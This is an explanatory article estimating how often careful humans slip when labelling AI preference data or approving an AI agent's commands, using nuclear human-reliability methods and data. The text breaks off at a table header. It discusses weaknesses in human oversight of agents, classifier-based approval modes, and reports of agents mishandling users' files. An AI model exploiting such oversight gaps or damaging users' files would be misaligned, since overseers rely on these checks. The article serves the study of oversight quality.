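# Human slip rates as a floor on AI feedback and oversight quality

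## What slips are, and where people give feedback to AI or review it

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge the systems' output. For example, an annotator might read two responses to a question about drug doses and prefer response A. The better response was on the left in the previous pair, but the labelling tool has swapped the order, so response A is now on the right. The annotator clicks left out of habit, and the tool records a preference for B. The annotator knew the right answer and meant to give it, but the label is wrong, and nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from the other labels.

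A programmer who supervises an AI agent, a model that runs commands and changes files on its own, can slip in the same way. When the agent requests permission to delete a folder, the programmer may mean to refuse but press the key that allows it.

Psychologists call such errors slips. The word covers only part of what goes wrong when people judge AI, and often the smaller part.

### Slips and their neighbours

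The psychologist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as "the performance of an action that was not what was intended". He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including one in which a soiled shirt ended up in the toilet instead of the laundry basket. He excluded errors in choosing goals, solving problems and making decisions. Two years later, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, he described slips from the user's side as cases where the intention was proper but the result did not conform to it.

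James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, sorts errors by intention. An error is a slip or a lapse if the person meant to act but the action did not go as planned. It is a mistake if the action went as planned but missed its goal, probably because the plan was wrong. A patient may get the wrong dose because a physician slipped and wrote 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, or because the physician made the mistake of adjusting the dose with the wrong formula.

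Deliberate rule-breaking needs its own category. In *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) call it a violation when people knowingly break a rule without meaning any harm. Their example is a job that requires workers to go back and forth between two locations, changing into and out of radiation gear. The workers learn to do everything at the far location in one visit, and usually nothing bad happens.

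Applied to AI work, the classification looks like this:

| Error | What happens | Comparing two responses | Approving an agent's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The intention is right, the action goes wrong | The annotator means A and clicks B | The reviewer means to refuse and presses "allow" |
| Lapse | Memory or attention fails for a moment | After two long responses, the annotator loses track of which one had the invented citation | The reviewer plans to check for a backup first, takes a phone call, and allows the deletion unchecked |
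| Misreading | The person takes in the wrong information from clear text | The annotator overlooks the word "not" | The reviewer reads "staging" where the command names the production database |
| Mistake | The person acts as planned on a wrong judgement | The annotator believes a false claim and prefers the response that repeats it | The reviewer does not know that the script erases files |
| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | The annotator picks the longer response unread, against instructions, to finish sooner | The reviewer allows everything unread, although the employer requires a check |

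Misreadings belong with slips and lapses. Reason lists them as recognition failures and says expectation plays a large part in them. For example, train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because the signal at that spot has always been green for them before.

The swapped-order case fits what Norman called a mode error, an action that suits a different situation from the current one. In one of his many computer examples, a user of an experimental text editor typed the word "edit" while the program was waiting for commands, which deleted the whole manuscript and then removed the ability to undo the deletion. Reason attributes about 40 percent of absent-minded slips to a strong habit that takes over from the intended action. He gives the example of a Welsh bus driver who in 1982 took a double-decker under a low bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people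 died.

Slips can occur at approval prompts. For example, a reviewer who has allowed forty harmless commands may read the forty-first, decide to refuse it, and press "allow" out of habit. A reviewer who stopped reading at the twentieth prompt has not slipped in this sense, because they made no decision for the key press to contradict. Losing attention over a whole run of prompts is a different problem, and probably a bigger one. The log shows "allow" in both cases, and telling them apart requires knowing what the person intended, which labelling tools and agents do not record.

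According to a comparison that Forester and colleagues adapt from Reason, people usually catch their own slips quickly but often need someone else to point out their mistakes. Norman stressed that to catch a slip, people need feedback showing that what happened differs from what they meant. One of his subjects poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee. Forester and colleagues note that in nuclear plants, slips cause less trouble in the control room, where a wrong switch visibly changes something, than in maintenance, where the error can stay hidden for a long time. Preference labelling looks much more like maintenance, because the next pair appears after each click and a wrong choice has no visible effect.

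### From preference labels to a reward model

The annotator's click is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect preference labels, each of which records which of two responses a person thought better, and use them to train a reward model that scores any response. Third, they have the language model write many responses, score those with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the annotators in this last step, so a wrong label affects the language model only through the scores.

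Some labelling screens ask for a plain choice between two responses, and others also allow a tie. Some early projects used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint, and then reduced the answer to a binary signal for training. On that scale, hitting 2 instead of 3 has no effect on the training signal, because both count as A. Hitting 5 instead of 4 flips the label, but only on a pair the annotator found nearly equal. Confusing the two sides of the screen is worse, because it turns a 1 into an 8 and so flips the label on the pairs where the annotator was surest.

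Fact-checking will not reliably expose a flipped label either. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative, not absolutely correct.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, this becomes

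P(A preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r_A − r_B.

Δ is the reward gap, the difference between the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Then Δ = 2, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or about 0.88, so the model predicts that A will be chosen in about 88 of 100 comparisons. With a gap of 0 the prediction is 50–50, and with a gap of 5 it is 99.3 percent for A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88 percent.

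Developers train the reward model on the recorded choices by adjusting it to reduce the average penalty, which for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is about 0.69 when the two responses score the same and about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, so training tends to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's. If the annotator clicked the wrong side, the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are swapped, and that pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

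The 12 choices for B in the example need not be slips. People disagree, and the same person may waver between two decent responses. The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate term for a person who preferred A but clicked B, so when developers use it to fit a reward model, slips and real disagreement both shrink the estimated gap in quality between the two responses.

The share of today's preference data that still comes from people is not public. Lambert reports that AI-generated preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. They pay vendors for this data, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000.

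### Approval prompts

An agent that edits code or manages servers chooses its actions as it goes. Before some actions, such as running a command, changing a file or reaching an outside resource, the software around it pauses and shows the user an approval prompt, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls a runtime permission request. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop. Some prompts also offer "don't ask again". A user who picks that option while meaning to allow a single command has made a slip that also approves later actions.

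People often have little information when they approve an agent's actions. A survey of agent permission systems by Wang and colleagues, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. The command may not reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. A careful, alert reader can approve that command and lose files. This is a mistake by the definitions above, so reducing slips would not prevent it.

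User review played a part in 105 of those 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; a few reports involved both. Neither problem is a slip, so the figures give some idea of how much else goes wrong. They don't show that slips are rare here, since people may be less inclined to report their own wrong key press than a tool's bad behaviour.

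Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). These are self-reports and probably flattering. Even so, fewer than half said they read carefully, and a wrong approval is a slip only if the person was reading carefully. More of them, 76.6 percent, said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

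Since August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent on most subscription plans have sent each action to an automated classifier instead of a person, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. So people answer fewer prompts, and a larger share of the ones they answer are likely to matter.

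### What one error costs

Two rates describe these errors. The slip rate, written ε, is the probability that a recorded two-way answer is the opposite of the one the person would give on a careful reading, because of a slip, a lapse or a misreading. It applies to both labels and approvals. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions or faulty items that a reviewer lets through for any reason. If an agent proposes 200 harmful actions and the reviewer allows 30, the miss rate is 15 percent. The programmer who carefully reads "python3 setup.py" and allows it adds to the miss rate but not the slip rate.

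Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 1 percent, so about 100 of 10,000 preference labels are wrong. Each wrong label does a little damage, but the reward model learns from all the labels together, and the correct labels on similar responses mostly outweigh it. This holds as long as the slips are roughly random. If a confusing screen makes annotators err in favour of one kind of response, the wrong labels all bias the reward model in the same direction, and collecting more labels does not help.

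Most actions that people are asked to approve are harmless, so most accidental approvals do no damage. Accidentally refusing a harmless action causes some delay. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful and ε is again 1 percent, slips let a harmful action through about once in 100,000 prompts. But when that happens, the command runs, and no other reviewer's answer offsets the slip. If slips are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful proposals gets through by a slip is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

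The harm a slip causes depends little on the slip itself. When Anthropic graded the harm in its agent's sessions, 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code. The same key press can allow any of these. Reason notes that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while wrongly operating a control at a power station was one of the events necessary for the Chernobyl explosion.

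The question is how much error would remain if every annotator and reviewer were competent, honest and willing. Such people would have the knowledge they need, and they would not click through pairs or approve prompts without reading them, whether to finish sooner or because reading is a chore. They would still sometimes record the opposite of what they would say on a careful reading. The slip rate is how often they do this, and the floor is the part of that rate that would remain after every practical improvement in working conditions, training and interface.

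Reason holds that errors "cannot be eradicated", though better conditions can make them rarer and easier to recover from. Forester and colleagues add that even simple slips frequently have an outside cause, such as a momentary distraction. If both are right, the floor on slip rates depends on the task and the conditions, and no single number applies to people in general. There is little reason to expect the same floor for two annotators doing the same job if one uses a tool that swaps sides between pairs and the other uses a tool that shows the chosen response again before storing it.

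## How often people slip in routine tasks

Engineers who calculate the risk of a reactor accident need to know how often a valve sticks and how often an operator closes the wrong valve. Human reliability analysis provides the operator error rates. Its basic measure is the human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, for a defined task under stated conditions. If operators read a gauge 1,000 times and get the value wrong twice, the human error probability for that task is 0.002.

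The nuclear error rates include some errors that are not slips. Boring and Gertman's (2016) *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, counts as an error any action outside some limit of acceptability, including a failure to act, and excludes only malevolent behaviour. This definition covers an operator who misreads a gauge as well as one who reads it correctly but misunderstands what it means. The nuclear figures are therefore most informative about slips in tasks that leave little to misunderstand, such as checking whether a lamp is lit.

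### Building a probability from steps

The original method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and others developed at Sandia, a US government laboratory. A draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presented the method, and the final handbook followed in 1983. A companion volume, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), worked through an example in which operators respond to a small leak of reactor coolant.

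The analyst starts by visiting the plant and questioning operators about the task until the analyst could more or less do it. Then the analyst breaks the task into steps and lists the errors that could plausibly happen at each one. In the first step of the example, the operator has to keep the coolant's pressure and temperature within an allowed range. That means reading the pressure from a chart recorder and the temperature from a digital display, and comparing them with a curve on a sheet of paper taped beside a computer terminal. Bell and Swain took a nominal probability for each possible error from the handbook's tables:

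| Possible error | Nominal probability |
|---|---|
| Skipping the whole step, in a long written procedure with no boxes to tick | 0.01 |
| Misreading the chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Misreading the digital display | 0.001 |
| Misreading the curve | 0.01 |

The operator completes the step correctly only by avoiding all four errors, so the probabilities of avoiding each one multiply: 0.99 × 0.994 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.973. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 2.7 percent. Adding the four error probabilities also gives 2.7 percent, and this shortcut works whenever the probabilities are small.

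The operator also has to use the heater switches, but Bell and Swain assigned no error to that step. Someone who turns a heater the wrong way sees the effect almost immediately and can correct it. An annotator who clicks the wrong response gets no such signal, so an analyst applying THERP to a labelling tool would have to include that error.

A "nominal" probability makes no allowance for local conditions. The analyst next adjusts it for performance-influencing factors, which the older documents call performance shaping factors. If a plant labels its controls badly, the analyst raises the probability towards the top of its range. An error factor sets the range, and in this example it is 3 for every error in the table. Dividing and multiplying the chart-recorder figure by 3 gives 0.002 and 0.018, which Bell and Swain treat as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values to expect across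 situations. The analyst then allows for links between errors and for the chance that someone catches them, and combines everything into a probability for the whole task.

Little of this rests on measurement. Bell and Swain write that few actual error counts from nuclear plants existed, and that most of the handbook's values are extrapolated from tasks elsewhere that demand similar behaviour. The uncertainty ranges are subjective judgements, not statistical confidence limits. The sources listed in the 1980 draft include industrial and military records, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Swain and Guttmann thought the results good enough for comparing designs within a plant and for "gross comparisons" among plants. The 0.001 for a digital display is an informed estimate, and even its first digit is uncertain.

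The values also assume that the plant is running normally, the operator has at least six months' experience in the job and is under no more than the optimal level of stress, and the control room is reasonably comfortable. Hanover College's *Calculation of Human Error Probability* (2000) reproduces two other handbook values that indicate how much conditions can matter. The probability of picking the wrong control from a group that differs only in its labels is 0.003. The probability of turning a control the wrong way, under stress, when the design goes against what most people expect, is 0.5. Choosing between identical buttons marked A and B resembles the first case. Using a tool that swaps the responses between pairs has something in common with the second, although preference labelling rarely involves comparable stress.

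### Adjusting for conditions

Later methods turned the adjustment into explicit arithmetic. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an earlier edition of the NRC's training course, teach one called SPAR-H. It starts from just two nominal values, 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for a diagnosis, and the analyst multiplies the relevant one by a number for each of eight factors. Some of the multipliers for actions are:

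| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| Barely enough time | 10 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Highly complex task | 5 |
| Little experience or training | 3 |
| Poor interface | 10 |
| Missing or misleading information on the interface | 50 |
| Degraded fitness, for instance from fatigue | 5 |

An operator with barely enough time and a poor interface thus gets 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 0.1, or one error in ten attempts. Multiplying can get out of hand. A diagnosis under high stress (2), with barely enough time (10) and degraded fitness (5), comes out at 0.01 × 100 = 1, which would mean that the person always fails. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors. If p is the nominal probability and M the product of the multipliers, the corrected probability is

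pM / (p(M − 1) + 1),

which gives 1/1.99, or about 0.50, for the diagnosis.

Kelly and Boring put average performance between 1 error in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They reserve rates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for exceptionally good performance, and add that people in regulated industries are tempted to set these rates unrealistically low.

The NRC's current method, the 2022 *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, divides an action into five functions, any of which can fail: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, carrying out the decision, and coordinating between teams. When someone labels a pair of responses, slips and misreadings are mainly failures of detection and execution, while failures of understanding and decision are mostly mistakes. IDHEAS-ECA is more useful here than THERP because an analyst can leave out the functions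 that depend mainly on knowledge and judgement.

IDHEAS-ECA has 20 performance-influencing factors in four groups: environment, system, people and task. Three of them set the starting probability of error: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17, which include fatigue, time pressure, interruptions and the interface, have weights that raise it. Analysts separately calculate the chance that the person runs out of time by comparing the distribution of time the action might need with the distribution of time available.

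The standard IDHEAS-ECA formula adds up the increases from each weight, whereas SPAR-H multiplies its factors together. The analyst multiplies the starting probability by 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …, where each w is the weight of one adverse factor. Weights of 10, 5 and 2 then raise the probability 15-fold, while multiplying them together would raise it 100-fold. For a tired annotator in a hurry, the choice between adding and multiplying affects the estimate more than most of the measured data do.

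IDHEAS-ECA rests on broader evidence than THERP does. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, sorts results from a large literature review into 27 tables, 20 of which each cover one performance-influencing factor. The results come from plant operations, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, though some still come from expert judgement. Xing and colleagues note that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions.

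### Counts from Korean control rooms

Direct counts are better than either method where they exist. The best large set comes from HuREX, a project of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) reported its results for the NRC in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*. Between 2017 and 2019 the institute collected 165 records of regular training sessions, in which licensed crews practised on full-scale simulators of a digital control room. The sessions covered 20 scenarios, from a failed valve to a complete loss of power. The HuREX procedure calls for at least two or three specialists to review recordings of what operators did and said, classify each action as one of 22 task types, and mark the errors.

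| Task | Example | Errors / opportunities | Rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a parameter with a limit | Is the coolant pressure under a set value? | 1 / 6,930 | 0.014% | 0.003–0.056% |
| Checking an indicator | Is the valve closed? | 19 / 9,572 | 0.20% | 0.13–0.29% |
| Evaluating a trend | Is the pressure rising steeply? | 4 / 2,121 | 0.19% | 0.08–0.40% |
| Reading a simple value | What is the pump's flow rate? | 0 / 334 | 0% | 0.001–0.57% |
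| Operating a discrete control: omitted | The operator never closes the valve | 34 / 2,762 | 1.23% | – |
| Operating a discrete control: wrong action | The operator closes a different valve | 3 / 2,762 | 0.11% | – |

Park and colleagues give a single interval for both kinds of control error together, from 1.0 to 1.7 percent. They calculate their intervals with a Bayesian method that in effect adds half an error and one opportunity to each count. No errors in 334 readings therefore gives an estimate of 0.5/335, or about 0.15 percent, rather than zero, and the true value could plausibly be several times higher. The comparison figure is also less reliable than its 6,930 comparisons suggest, since one more error would have doubled it.

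Operators omitted a control action about eleven times as often as they carried out a wrong one. Omissions do less harm to preference labels, because a labelling tool normally waits for the annotator to choose, so an omitted click delays the label instead of producing a false one. The same is not true of omitted checks, which are discussed below with approval prompts.

The counts probably leave out some harmless slips, because the project distinguishes "unsafe acts", which could directly or indirectly harm the plant's safety, from actions that merely depart from procedure. But the crews were handling faults and emergencies, which is harder than a quiet shift and would raise the rates. The counts also include errors that the crew later corrected, which makes them the right comparison for a label that nobody looks at again.

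Error rates vary more in maintenance work. Preischl and Hellmich (2013), in *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*, derived rates from real plant events instead of simulators. Workers erred about 1 time in 490 on a circuit breaker task and 1 in 33 when connecting a cable. The rates differ by a factor of about 15, even though both tasks are routine manual jobs for trained people in the same industry.

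### Copying, typing and screening

Some office and research tasks are closer than nuclear operators' work to the feedback task of reading long passages and clicking on the better one. Copying is especially useful because the researcher knows what the person was trying to enter, so a wrong character cannot be a difference of opinion.

Garza and colleagues pooled studies of clinical research data in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. When one person typed data from a form into a database once, about 0.29 percent of fields were wrong. When people first had to find the information in a patient's medical record, 6.57 percent were wrong. Both jobs end with someone typing a value into a field, so most of this more than twentyfold difference must come from the searching and interpreting beforehand. Errors in those steps can be slips, such as taking a date from the wrong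 line, but they can also be misunderstandings of what the record means.

Screening abstracts for a systematic review is like preference labeling in that a person reads a passage and gives a two-way answer. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) examined 329,332 decisions by 86 reviewers in 25 reviews. Judged against the reviews' later decisions, 10.76 percent were wrong. This is a very loose upper limit on the reviewers' slip rate, because abstracts often leave out information the reviewer needs, and two careful people can disagree about whether a study qualifies.

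In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,000 volunteers copied sentences online, and about 1.2 percent of characters were still wrong when they finished a sentence. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports a rate of 2.3 percent among 37,000 volunteers typing on phones. Both rates count only the errors left after people had corrected what they noticed and cared to fix. The rates are per character, for people typing fast in a test where a wrong letter had no consequences for them. A single click on one of two large buttons should go wrong much less often.

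| Task | Design | Denominator | Error rate | What the errors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-breaker task (Preischl and Hellmich) | Operating experience at German plants | Times the task came up | 0.20% | Slips and mistakes |
| Cable connection (Preischl and Hellmich) | Operating experience at German plants | Times the task came up | 3.0% | Slips and mistakes |
| Single data entry (Garza and colleagues) | Meta-analysis of clinical data | Database fields | 0.29% | Mainly slips and misreadings |
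| Extraction from medical records (Garza and colleagues) | Meta-analysis of clinical data | Database fields | 6.57% | Slips and mistakes |
| Abstract screening (Wang and colleagues) | Decisions from 25 systematic reviews | 329,332 decisions | 10.76% | Slips, mistakes and disagreement |
| Typing on a keyboard (Dhakal and colleagues) | Online copying test, 168,000 people | Characters in the finished text | 1.2% | Slips and misreadings left uncorrected |
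| Typing on a phone (Palin and colleagues) | Online copying test, 37,000 people | Characters in the finished text | 2.3% | Slips and misreadings left uncorrected |

Laboratory research on pointing commonly assumes that 4 percent of clicks miss, but this figure is a convention and doesn't measure how often careful people miss. Researchers use it to compare people who favour speed with people who favour accuracy, replacing each target's real width with the width that 4 percent of the person's clicks would have missed. Besides, a click that misses a button in a labelling tool usually lands on empty screen and does nothing. The annotator has to hit the other button to flip a label.

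The rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 50, and much of the difference comes from how much judgement each task requires. The low rates come from tasks with one obvious right answer, but the cable connection and the typing tests also require little judgement and still have error rates above 1 in 100.

### An estimate for one label

The Korean counts make it possible to build a rough slip rate for a preference label in the way THERP builds one for a control-room task. Take an easy pair: two short answers to a factual question, of which one contains a clear error that the annotator knows to be an error. The annotator has to read the deciding detail, compare the two responses, and click the one they prefer. The closest HuREX tasks are an indicator check, a parameter comparison and a wrong action on a discrete control:

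| Step | HuREX task | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Read the deciding detail | Indicator check | 0.0020 |
| Compare the responses | Parameter comparison | 0.0001 |
| Click the intended side | Discrete control, wrong action | 0.0011 |
| **Total** | | **0.0032** |

So ε is about 0.3 percent, or 32 flipped labels in 10,000. The sum excludes omitted control actions, for the reason above. The estimate is slightly high because it counts every misreading or wrong comparison as a flipped label.

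If the small number of errors in the data were the only problem, the result would be fairly secure, since a rough calculation from the same counts puts it between about 0.2 and 0.5 percent. It is also very close to the 0.29 percent error rate for single data entry, in which a person likewise reads something, finds the right place and enters it. The agreement is partly luck, because people entering data can see and correct some of their errors before the researchers count them. Still, two quite different sources both point to a few errors per thousand for short, unambiguous tasks, which is also within Kelly and Boring's range for average performance.

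The comparison step is the weakest part of the estimate. Checking whether a pressure is below a limit takes a glance at two numbers, but deciding which of two answers is better may take minutes, and the annotator has to remember which answer had which fault. The 0.0001 rate doesn't cover this added opportunity for lapses. Replacing it with the indicator-check rate, on the grounds that holding two texts in mind is at least as error-prone as looking at one lamp, would raise the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.5 percent.

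### From licensed crews to paid annotators

HuREX operators are licensed professionals with years of training. Annotators often are not, so they might slip far more often. Park and colleagues have some evidence on this from a second project, in which Idaho National Laboratory gave the same scenarios to 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students. Everyone worked alone on simplified simulators. On the more complicated of two simulators, students made 86 errors in 9,048 opportunities (0.95 percent) and operators made 28 in 9,360 (0.30 percent). The gap was smaller on the simpler one, where students had an error rate of 0.94 percent and operators 0.65 percent.

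The difference between students and operators depended on the task. On the more complicated simulator, students failed to identify the overall state of the plant correctly in 9 of 30 cases, while operators never failed in 30. That difference reflects knowledge, so these errors are mistakes rather than slips. For indicator checks, where knowledge matters less, students erred in 22 of 1,754 cases (1.3 percent) and operators in 10 of 1,786 (0.6 percent). Operators omitted a discrete control action 8 times in 1,041, and students 3 times in 963. The counts are small, but they give no evidence that experience makes people less likely to forget a step.

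Licensed operators also made more errors on indicator checks here than in the full-scale control room, 0.6 percent against 0.2 percent. Here they worked alone, as annotators typically do, and used an unfamiliar, simplified interface. Using their error rate for the reading step raises the estimate for one label from 0.3 percent to about 0.7 percent, and using the students' rate raises it to about 1.4 percent. Both estimates are probably better for a new annotator than the one based on full crews.

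The tasks also differ in length. Checking an indicator involves one fact, while comparing two long responses might require an annotator to read twenty claims correctly. At an error rate of 0.2 percent per claim, the chance of misreading at least one is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4 percent. Most of those misreadings would not change the annotator's preference. If one in four did, they would flip about 1 percent of labels, and errors in comparing the responses and clicking the choice would add another 0.1 percent. The one-in-four figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. But the calculation shows why an error rate from short readings cannot be applied directly to long texts, even if annotators were as careful as reactor operators.

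Working conditions also affect the slip rate. An annotator near the end of a shift with a quota to meet faces both fatigue and time pressure. The table below applies SPAR-H's multipliers for these factors to the original 0.32 percent. The last column uses the same numbers but adds the increases instead of multiplying, as IDHEAS-ECA does. IDHEAS-ECA has its own weights, so the column shows only the effect of adding.

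| Conditions | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| As in the HuREX sessions | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Fatigue (×5) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Barely enough time (×10) | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Both | 16% | 4.5% |
| Both, with high stress (×2) | 24% | 4.8% |

The 24 percent includes SPAR-H's correction for three adverse factors; without it the figure would be 32 percent. A slip rate of 16 percent is hard to believe, because an annotator would have to answer about a third of the pairs by coin toss to reach it, and someone doing that has stopped paying attention. The additive figures look more plausible, but even those may be too high. The HuREX crews were already dealing with simulated emergencies, so their rates presumably include some stress, and multiplying by a factor for stress counts it twice. Also, "barely enough time" describes an operator who must finish before something breaks, whereas most annotators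 can take another minute over a hard pair, though they may earn less per hour. SPAR-H's multiplier for extra time is 0.1, which would bring the label's slip rate down to 0.03 percent, but only if the annotator used the time to read.

A slip rate of a few tenths of a percent is a reasonable working figure for a rested annotator who knows the subject, uses a clear tool and reads short responses. With long responses or little practice, the rate is more likely to be around 1 percent, and fatigue combined with a tight quota could raise it to several percent. The first figure is supported by actual counts, but the last depends mostly on multipliers that experts chose for reactor operators.

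Reading a one-line command in an approval prompt and pressing "allow" or "refuse" resembles an indicator check followed by a control action, which again gives a slip rate of about 0.3 percent. But a careful reviewer often has to do something first, such as look for a backup or open the script that the command will run. The reviewer can answer the prompt without doing that check, whereas a labelling tool does not move on until the labeller clicks. If reviewers forget the check as often as HuREX crews left out a control action, about 1.2 percent of the time, then forgotten checks outnumber misread commands and wrong key presses combined by about four to one.

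## Whether human error has a minimum rate

A slip rate of 0.3 percent for an easy preference label might be close to the best people can do, or it might keep falling as tools and working conditions improve. Calling the remaining slips "irreducible" assumes that improvement stops somewhere above zero. Nuclear safety analysts have argued about a similar limit for decades, because their methods sometimes produce error probabilities too low to believe.

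### Limits that analysts set by hand

Suppose an accident becomes serious only if operators fail at three separate actions, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three occur in one in a billion such accidents. Few analysts would defend that number. *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (Electric Power Research Institute, 2010) explains that the methods rest on sparse data and may miss important causes of failure. Analysts also generally expect crews to have some inherent limit to their reliability, although nobody knows what it is.

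Analysts therefore substitute a minimum when a calculated probability falls too low. EPRI describes several versions:

| Method or guide | Minimum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1792, the NRC's guide to good practice | About 1 in 100,000 | All operator failures in one accident sequence, combined |
| NARA | Several "human performance limiting values", depending on conditions | A single function that operators must perform |
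| MERMOS | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | A residual added to every calculated probability |
| SPAR-H | 0.0000125, or 1 in 80,000 | The lowest result the method's arithmetic allows |

The reasoning in NUREG-1792 is that analysts can hardly rule out a random event, such as a heart attack, that would defeat several actions at once. In MERMOS, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the failure scenarios that anyone can identify, and then adds a residual probability P_r for the rest:

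P(failure) = Σ P(identified scenarios) + P_r

If the identified scenarios add up to 1 in a million and the residual is 1 in 20,000, the residual makes up 98 percent of the total. SPAR-H needs no separate rule because it allows only fixed reductions to its starting values.

EPRI concluded that all these limits reflect their authors' judgement and that "none is grounded on objective evidence". It recommended minimum values anyway, to account for causes of failure that nobody has thought of. An analyst can allow for a confusing display or a missing procedure, but cannot calculate the effect of a problem that nobody has imagined. Leaving such problems out amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

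For single, simple functions, EPRI proposed three values of its own: 1 in 10,000 for actions under time constraints or possible distraction, 1 in 100,000 for well-practised actions with plenty of time and a low workload, and 1 in a million for cases where time is so ample that failure is "almost inconceivable". EPRI set the 1 in 10,000 somewhat below the typical failure probability of the hardware, so that the human limit would not outweigh equipment failures in the calculation. This is sensible for a risk model, but it means the number reflects the reliability of the equipment more than that of people.

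Practice at US power plants was just as varied. EPRI received seven replies to an informal survey of utilities, and three of them reported a minimum for individual failures. The minimums in use ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. They rarely mattered, because the usual methods seldom give very low probabilities for a single action. One utility had replaced 3 of 253 calculated values with its minimum.

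Minimum probabilities for combined failures matter more and can distort the results. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, give an example of two accident sequences that each require three operator failures. An analyst who assigns each sequence the minimum of 1 in 100,000 gets a total of 2 in 100,000. But if the minimum represents a crew member's heart attack, the same heart attack would cause both sets of failures, and the total should still be 1 in 100,000. They add that a minimum doesn't help a plant improve, because it isn't tied to a particular cause. The NRC may have meant its figure only as a prompt to recheck a calculation, but analysts have often treated it as an absolute limit.

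Presley and colleagues take seriously the idea of "a fundamental limit on the performance of a crew or organization", made up of factors such as illness, major distractions and a poor safety culture. But they call the uncertainty about the minimum "irreducible" and do not claim to know that the errors themselves are.

Little of this applies to slips in AI feedback. The nuclear limits are for a whole crew failing at a function, often after hours in which alarms or colleagues could have prompted a correction, whereas an annotator's click usually becomes the label at once. The causes also differ, since a heart attack can stop an operator from closing a valve but does not make an annotator click the wrong response.

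### The lowest rates on record

Measured error rates are a better guide to how rare slips can get. In IDTABLE-21, Xing and colleagues list the lowest error probabilities they could find. They looked for tasks that people had performed many times with no known adverse factor present, or at least no prevalent one. Ideally, the people would also have had enough time and checked their own and each other's work, and nobody would have corrected errors before the count. Hardly any source met all these conditions.

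| Error | Errors / opportunities | Rate entered in the table |
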